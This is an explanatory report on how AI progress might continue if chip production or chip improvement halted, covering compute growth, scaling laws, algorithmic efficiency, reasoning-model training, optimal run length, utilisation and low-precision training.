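# Would AI progress continue if hardware stopped growing? Fixed compute, algorithmic progress and smaller models

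## What would it mean for AI hardware to stop growing?

AI systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised computer chips, and developers have generally used more chips, or faster ones, to build each new generation. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, estimates that the amount of computation used to build the most advanced systems grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. The systems became far more capable over the same period, but researchers were also finding better methods, so it is hard to tell from these trends alone how much of the progress needed the extra hardware.

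Forecasters, governments that restrict chip exports, and people who want a treaty to limit AI development would all like to know what would happen if AI hardware stopped growing. But "stopped growing" could mean several things, which would leave the world with very different amounts of hardware. Chip designs could stop improving while factories keep producing chips, factories could close while the chips already installed keep running for years, or one country could lose its supply while others keep theirs.

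### Compute, models and chips

The usual measure is *compute*, the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can perform per second, written FLOP/s.

An AI *model* is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The number of parameters is the model's size. In *training*, the developer runs the model on an example, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question. *Training compute* is the FLOP a developer uses to produce one model. Developers also use *experimental compute* for research runs that never produce a released model.

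All of this work draws on one *stock of chips*, meaning all the AI chips in working order at a given time. New production adds to this stock each year. Since chips differ in speed, analysts usually count them in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. The running total was about 16 million if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. So if production had ended on the last day of 2025, working capacity would still have risen by roughly a quarter to two thirds as data centres installed chips already sold.

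### The factors of training compute

The compute in a single training run is a product of five things:

training compute = chips in the stock × share of them given to the run × peak speed per chip × utilisation × length of the run

*Utilisation* is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is always well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, 1,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI gives the same order of magnitude for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 300 times as much as in the H100 example.

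Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Because these factors multiply, fourfold growth in a year would correspond to about 1.7 times as many chips, runs 1.6 times as long and chips 1.5 times as fast. The split is approximate. When Epoch AI narrowed the sample from the ten largest models at any time to the five largest, the share due to the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%. Utilisation also seemed to improve by about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had usable figures, and the main analysis leaves it out.

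A hardware halt directly affects only two of the five factors, the number of chips and the speed of each chip. A developer can still give one run a larger share of the chips, let it run for longer or reduce the time chips sit idle. Training compute can therefore keep growing for a while after hardware stops growing, until the other three factors reach their limits.

### How fast hardware is growing

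Training compute has grown fastest. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the most advanced language models alone has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

The stock of chips has grown more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which means a doubling every seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times. The estimate comes from a trend line through quarterly chip sales up to late 2025, so strictly speaking it measures the flow. (When a flow grows at a steady exponential rate for long enough, the stock that it feeds grows at the same rate, which is why one number can serve for both.)

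Epoch AI reported a lower figure in October 2026. The capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The higher estimate includes that 2023 surge, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just as demand for chatbots took off, and this probably explains most of the difference. An older Epoch AI series, covering only Nvidia chips, shows growth of 2.3 times a year since 2019. About 2.5 times a year looks like the better guide to the current pace.

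Performance per dollar has improved even more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Almost none of that gain came before the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The rest of the growth in capacity comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5, which is close to the annual growth in capacity. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and power. But it suggests that rising budgets have contributed at least as much as better chips, and budget growth can stop much more suddenly than engineering progress can.

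### Four kinds of halt

Four cases cover most of what people have in mind when they imagine hardware stopping.

- *No better chips*: chip designs stop improving, but production continues.
- *Flat production*: factories make the same number of chips each year, so the stock keeps growing, but ever more slowly in percentage terms.
- *No new chips*: production ends, and the stock shrinks as chips fail.
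- *Restricted access*: one country or group of developers loses its supply while others continue.

An example shows how much these differ. Suppose today's stock is 100 units of computing capacity and has grown 2.5-fold over the past year, so that about 60 of the units are new. On the current trend, the capacity produced each year would keep growing 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that speed per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year over the long run, which leaves another factor of about 1.6 for the number of chips. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 5% of the stock fails each year.

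| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 100 | 245 | 608 | 1,515 | 3,783 | 9,453 |
| No better chips | 100 | 191 | 335 | 564 | 929 | 1,512 |
| Flat production | 100 | 155 | 207 | 257 | 304 | 349 |
| No new chips | 100 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 77 |
| Restricted access: the group cut off | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Restricted access: everyone else | 90 | 236 | 599 | 1,506 | 3,775 | 9,445 |

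Even if chips stopped improving, the stock of chips would still grow fifteenfold in five years, which is hardly a halt. But by the fifth year, factories would have to make more than ten times as many chips as they do now. If the price and power draw of a chip hadn't improved, buyers would also need more than ten times as much money and electricity for that year's chips. If they were unwilling to buy that many, this case would turn into the one where production stays flat.

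The flat production row assumes that 60 units of the same quality are made every year. Growth then falls from 55% in the first year to 15% in the fifth, and the stock would eventually level off at 1,200 units, where yearly failures would equal production. If designs kept improving while the number of chips stayed fixed, the result would match the "no better chips" row, because both factors are 1.6 in this example. Flat *spending* differs from flat production because the same budget buys faster chips each year.

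With no new chips, the amount of compute left would depend on the failure rate. At 10% a year instead of 5%, 59 of every 100 units would be left after five years instead of 77. Epoch AI ignores failures when it estimates today's growth, which is safe because additions far exceed losses. If additions stopped, estimates would have to include failures. But owners would also have less reason to retire working chips. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, and that period ends mostly because faster chips arrive, not because the old ones break. If nothing faster arrived, old chips could stay in frontier training until they broke.

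In the restricted-access example, the cut-off group starts with 10 units because about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The example is harsher than the real case, since Chinese developers still obtain some chips. In the table, the group's hardware barely shrinks, but its share of the world total falls from a tenth to less than a thousandth.

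### What could bring a halt about

No global halt of any of these kinds has occurred. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year before its November 2026 count, and the total computing power of the Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant, and a pause between chip generations could explain it.

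A gradual slowdown is easier to foresee than a full stop. Epoch AI argues that *lead times*, the delays between planning an AI project and using the result, will cause such a slowdown. The more compute a developer wants, the slower the kinds of construction it has to wait for. The middle column below gives the level of a developer's investment in compute at which each obstacle becomes the main one.

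| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

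Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Longer lead times slow growth because investors facing uncertain returns will want to see what one expansion earned before they pay for the next. On the spending trend of mid-2025, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays push the date to about 2035.

The argument for a slowdown is convincing, but the size of the effect is much less certain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years is normal, and Epoch AI itself allows that lead times might lengthen by only four months for each tenfold step. The slowdown also had not reached OpenAI's budget by 2026. The estimate starts from growth of 2.2 times a year in the company's compute spending, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the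 2025 figure.

Money could run short before construction capacity does. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the capital spending of the biggest cloud companies on course to exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year. They can borrow to cover the gap, but their borrowing presumably can't keep growing 70% a year for long.

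Shortages of parts can also hold production down. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory placed beside the processor) and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. Factories could have supplied processors for many more AI chips if there had been enough memory and packaging. This kind of shortage caps production until suppliers expand, so it looks like a temporary period of flat production.

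Only a more violent shock, such as a war or a major earthquake in Taiwan, could bring production of new AI chips close to zero. Epoch AI notes that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A new factory takes four to five years to complete, which gives a rough idea of how long the shortage might last.

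Electricity shortages and local opposition can prevent buyers from switching on chips that have already been made. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 AI data centres together could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. If towns refuse permits or power plants come late, finished chips can sit in warehouses. The stock of chips would then grow without adding to the computing capacity in use.

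Physical limits could stop chips from improving. Each generation of chips improves partly because its transistors are smaller, and manufacturers already work at close to the scale of individual atoms. Chips have also become faster by calculating with less precise numbers, since halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. They have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI judges that there is little or no room left to go lower. Better architectures could still raise speeds after both of these gains run out, so progress is more likely to slow gradually than to stop on a particular date.

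The last possible cause is political. A treaty could close chip factories, or it could leave them alone and limit the size of training runs, as some proposals would. Export controls lead to restricted access, the only one of the four cases that a large group of developers has already experienced. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since.

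## How much have AI capabilities depended on growing training compute?

Researchers have used two methods to estimate how much the growth in training compute has improved AI models. Some train a series of models that differ only in scale and measure how much the errors shrink as scale increases. Others compare the test scores of released models with the compute used to train them. The first method isolates the effect of scale better, but it measures errors in predicting text, which few people care about for their own sake. Test scores are a closer measure of ability, but released models also differ in their data and methods, which makes the effect of compute hard to separate.

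### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, the amount of training data and the training compute.

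The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built according to its results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms add up to the *reducible loss*, the only part of the loss that more compute can remove.

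Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. With fixed compute, a developer therefore has to trade model size against data. The loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the best use of ten times the compute is a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

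The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a clearly better fit, and one of the lead authors of the original paper confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted law is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

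If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and training data, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.178. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, a reduction of about a third. The original constants give a reduction of 30%. The table starts from the Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

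| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and yields a gain a third smaller. Each halving of the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. Steady percentage gains therefore require compute to keep multiplying. If a developer only added the same amount of compute each year, the gains would soon become tiny, and with constant compute and unchanged methods there would be none.

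The law predicts loss, but not how much a given drop in loss improves a model's capabilities. In the table, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the typical probability on the correct token from 13.9% to 15.5%, which sounds small. The models used to fit the law also had at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to today's largest models is a long extrapolation.

### From loss to capability

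The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best predict the actual scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones can then share a scale even if no model has taken them all. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

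Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared ECI scores with training compute across models and found a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, which corresponds to about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

The same slope can serve for better algorithms if they work like extra compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result would then be worth as much as a doubling of compute. Analysts call the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency *effective compute*. The sum for a typical year is:

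- Training compute grows 4.5-fold, which gives 6.5 × ln 4.5, or about 10 points.
- Algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points.

The total of 17 points a year is slightly above the 14 to 16 points a year that the best score has gained since 2024. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the best score would rise by about 7 points a year, slightly less than half the current rate. At that rate, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which took 14 months, would have taken nearly three years.

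This split is rough, and the slope is the weakest part. Later models usually had both more compute and better algorithms, so a comparison across all models credits compute with some of the gains from algorithms. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training methods were the same and only the scale differed. Converted to ECI points, their average slope is about 4, though it rests on only twelve models. The choice between the two slopes changes the picture considerably if the index rises 15 points a year:

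| Slope (points per log unit) | Points from 4.5× compute | Points left for algorithms | Yearly algorithmic gain this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.2× |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 9.5× |

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to settle how much AI capabilities have depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small, text-only training runs to 10-fold a year for the whole training process. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress would add the equivalent of about 7 ECI points a year at fixed compute, with a range of about 2 to 12. Compute figures for recent models are also poor because developers have published little about their training runs since 2024.

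Better hardware may also have caused some of the algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in fields as different as chess programs and logic solvers. This pattern is easier to explain if the two are linked, either because some algorithms only work well at large scale or because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI calls this argument speculative, but if it is right, algorithmic progress would slow when hardware progress did, leaving fewer than 7 points a year.

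Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They related the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to each model's training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Algorithmic progress shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, while the training compute of the best model grew almost 5,000-fold.

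The factor of 5,000 looks too high. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 took about as much compute as Grok 4, the factor would be around 600. On a logarithmic scale, that lowers compute's contribution by only a quarter, so compute would still contribute much more than shared algorithmic progress.

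A bigger problem is that GPT-4.5 is the best model in the sample, which leaves out OpenAI's o1. Ho and colleagues rate o1 clearly higher, and it came out two months before GPT-4.5. It was trained with a new method that soon made it possible to beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

### GPT-5 and the turn to reasoning

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. To continue the trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Yet GPT-5's capability score is higher than GPT-4.5's by the equivalent of about 13 ECI points, nearly a normal year's progress.

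Other leading models fit the same pattern. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them was OpenAI's o3, which scores about 22 points above GPT-4. Even with the higher slope of 6.5, tripling the compute accounts for only 7 of those points. The 4.5-fold yearly growth in the calculation above is for the largest training runs, which often didn't produce the best models.

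Larger training runs were still producing better models, though. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably built with similar methods, to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from having ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the Llama-based prediction. It scores about 12 ECI points above GPT-4. The slope of 6.5 predicts a gain of 15 points from the extra compute alone, and two years of better methods should have added to that. The smaller actual gain is another reason to think that slope is too high.

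OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. The Chinchilla law describes *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Post-training* then prepares the model for use. Around September 2024, developers began to put much more effort into a kind of post-training called *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The resulting *reasoning models* write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

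Developers previously spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, so even a large percentage increase in post-training added little to total training compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

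Reinforcement learning still needs chips because the model has to make many attempts at each problem, and each attempt uses inference compute, which increases with model size. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the compute used for this kind of training grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months, and the next tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the entire run by more than five. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought this pace could last little more than a year, and it expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

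OpenAI's total use of compute kept rising even when its final training run got smaller with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore shows that a smaller final run can produce a better model, but we can infer much less from it about whether OpenAI could have built the model without more chips overall.

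Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the same chips can answer only about a hundredth as many questions. Part of o3's lead over GPT-4 comes from this extra compute, which training compute figures don't include.

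Developers are also using far more inference in their own research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. With no new chips, this work would take chip time away from customers, experiments or the next training run.

### Could small budgets catch up?

Diminishing returns can also serve as an argument that growing compute will soon matter less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on each new model, forever. Both start with the same budget. Chips give 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, and both developers benefit equally. The effective compute of the meek developer therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The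 leader also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years the difference in loss between their models is

gap = 1070 × (3.9ᵗ × C₀)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14ᵗ × C₀)^−0.155

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The constants come from the original Chinchilla fit.

The gap widens and then narrows. It peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much. After twenty years it is about 0.01, but by then the leader would be paying over $100 trillion for a single model, so its spending would have to level off long before. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap looks much the same if growth in the leader's investment slows or stops after five years, because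 the leader was already paying a great deal for very small reductions in loss. On this view, leading developers would lose little if they could no longer increase their compute.

The argument depends on some strong assumptions. Every algorithmic improvement has to reach everyone and help a $1,000 training run as much as a huge one, which may well be false. Both models also have to learn from the same fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data could change this by letting models learn things that human text doesn't teach. They expect extra inference to run into the same diminishing returns as extra training, but they are less sure of this for new training methods. Their data are mixed too. The best models at a fixed low price have been closing in on the best models overall, but among models of a fixed size, the gap seemed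 to stay constant or even grow.

The most doubtful assumption is that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on elementary arithmetic, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. They also translate loss into scores on MMLU, an older exam, and again find that the gap closes, but this happens on any test with a maximum score once both models get near it.

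ECI has no maximum, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues report that ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. If that continues, a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year extends its lead over the meek developer by 5 to 8 points a year. Mertens and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with "Meek Models", likewise conclude that developers without superior access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

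Models that need less compute do catch up with any fixed level of performance. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the abilities of the most advanced models are likely to be widely available within a year, in open models that can run on a personal computer. By then the leading models have improved further, partly because their developers have more compute. If nobody's compute grew, the part of the lead that comes from compute would stop widening, and small developers could catch up only by finding better algorithms than the leaders had.

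## How much larger could training runs get on the chips that already exist?

Even the largest training runs occupy a small part of the world's AI chips, and only for some months. Without more or faster chips, a developer can still increase training compute by giving a run a larger share of its chips, training for longer or using the chips more fully. It can also calculate with less precise numbers or try to obtain other people's chips. Each of these options has a limit, and some of the limits are quite low.

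### Giving the run more chips

Most research compute is not used to train released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, plus about $2 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D money went to *final training runs*, which produced the released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI thinks it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would cost roughly $400 million at typical rental prices. The spending totals are partly projections because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024.

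Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

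The tenth is a share of a whole year's spending, so it depends on both how many chips the runs used and how long they lasted. It therefore doesn't show that a run could grow tenfold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 to nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents during 2024. If GPT-4.5 used about 60,000 of them in the middle of that year, it occupied roughly 30% of the fleet while it trained. Even by switching off ChatGPT, OpenAI could only have about tripled the number of chips in that run.

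There is probably more room now, because OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that leading developers could keep growing their training runs fivefold a year for one or two more years by using a larger share of their chips for training. That forecast assumed their stock of chips would also grow about 2.2 times a year. Even then, two years of fivefold growth would require training's share to rise about fivefold. With a fixed stock, the same rise in share would allow only one year of fivefold growth.

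### Letting the run last longer

In theory, a developer could also leave a run going for years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why nobody does. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the model by a certain date. If it waits before buying chips, it gets faster ones for the same money, but has less time to use them. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years that ends on the chosen date performs an amount of computation proportional to

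L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time available, and the second is the penalty for starting earlier, with worse chips. The product is largest when L = 1/g, so faster progress makes the best run shorter.

Better algorithms are another reason to delay a run, because a developer largely fixes its methods when the run begins, so their growth rate is part of g. Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a best run length of 3.6 years from hardware progress alone and 1.2 years with algorithms included. Including rising budgets shortened it to 6.5 months, since a developer that waits also has more money. Epoch AI now leaves budgets out of its main estimate because developers can add new chips during a run. It assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year per dollar and algorithms threefold, which gives a best length of 1/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) years, or 8.6 months.

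A halt in hardware growth removes the ln 1.35 term, which is much smaller than the other. The table shows the formula's results for several rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best run if hardware improves 1.35× a year | Best run if hardware stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 5.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 3× | 8.6 months | 11 months |
| 2× | 12 months | 17 months |
| 1.5× | 17 months | 30 months |

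A hardware halt by itself lengthens the optimal training run by only about a quarter, from 8.6 to 11 months. If it also slowed algorithmic progress, developers would gain less by waiting to start a run, and runs of two years or more could make sense.

The 11-month figure assumes a fixed fleet of chips. If chips stopped improving but a developer could still add 60% more of them each year, the full version of the model gives about nine months. The fleet would be smallest in the first months of the run, so a developer would lose less computation by starting later with better methods.

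Training times are already moving towards this limit. Epoch AI finds that they have grown about 1.4-fold a year for the largest language models since 2020, compared with 1.2-fold for notable models of all kinds since 2010. If the trend for the largest models continues, their training times will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend, a typical frontier run in late 2026 should last about seven months. Extending it to 11 months would lengthen it by a factor of 1.6. A developer whose runs still took four months, as GPT-4.5's probably did, could nearly triple their length.

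It's not clear that developers reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that the lengths of past runs are consistent with all of the model's upper limits except the shortest, but don't support its account of how researchers choose a length. A reply to the post defends a limit of about a year but allows that, in practice, developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. They would still face that pressure if hardware stopped growing, because competitors would still be releasing models.

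### Wasting less of the chips' time

Training software rarely reaches half of a chip's peak speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation on Nvidia's B300 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports the same average for the main part of a run on up to 512 chips, with a peak of 31%. xAI was reaching only about 11% across roughly 500,000 chips, according to an internal memo described by The Information. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low but said most competitors struggle to pass 40%. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy*, a Polish summary of the same reporting, puts Meta and Google at 40–46%.

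Much of the waste comes from splitting one model across many chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the resulting loss at 10–15% on 64 chips. If each chip handles only some of the model's layers, it also has to wait for the chips before it, which wastes another 15–25% in a typical four-stage arrangement. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning work to machines at random can make training two to three times slower.

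If 40% is a realistic target, a developer at 30% could train 1.3 times as fast, and one at 21% nearly twice as fast. xAI could train almost four times as fast, unless its 11% includes idle time between runs, which better training software wouldn't recover. A halt would help a little, because engineers could keep tuning their software for the same chips instead of starting again with each new generation.

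Other changes would lower utilisation. A run that uses a larger share of the chips requires more communication between them. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model spends so much time generating attempts, and Denain and Wu assume a clearly lower utilisation for it.

### Calculating with less precise numbers

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, and chips do this faster when each number has fewer bits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with BF16, the older 16-bit standard for training, and four to six times as fast with 4-bit numbers (FP4). Nvidia describes FP8 training as widely adopted, so for many developers FP4 is the only step left. FP4 requires chips with circuits for it, such as Blackwell, which Epoch AI estimates supplied most of OpenAI's computing power by the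 end of 2025. H100s lack these circuits, and a halt in hardware growth would leave their owners without a replacement.

A 4-bit number in Nvidia's format can take only 15 values, between −6 and 6. To cover a useful range, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them all. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in this format and compared it with a version trained in FP8, an 8-bit format. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training, and the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% by the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%, but the 4-bit model was two or three points worse at programming.

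Nvidia kept about 16% of the main layers in BF16 because training failed when all of them used FP4. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tested an improved method on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, which ended with losses 1.2% and 0.8% above those of BF16 training. The 8-billion-parameter model still broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used FP4. The ranking of methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so a developer can't use a short test to check whether FP4 is safe for a huge run.

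Under the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the compute of a run on Chinchilla's scale raises the loss by about 1%, so a loss gap of 1% could cancel a doubling in speed. The comparison is rough, and the test scores suggest that the real damage is smaller. Nvidia could also shrink the gap by switching to BF16 for the last part of training.

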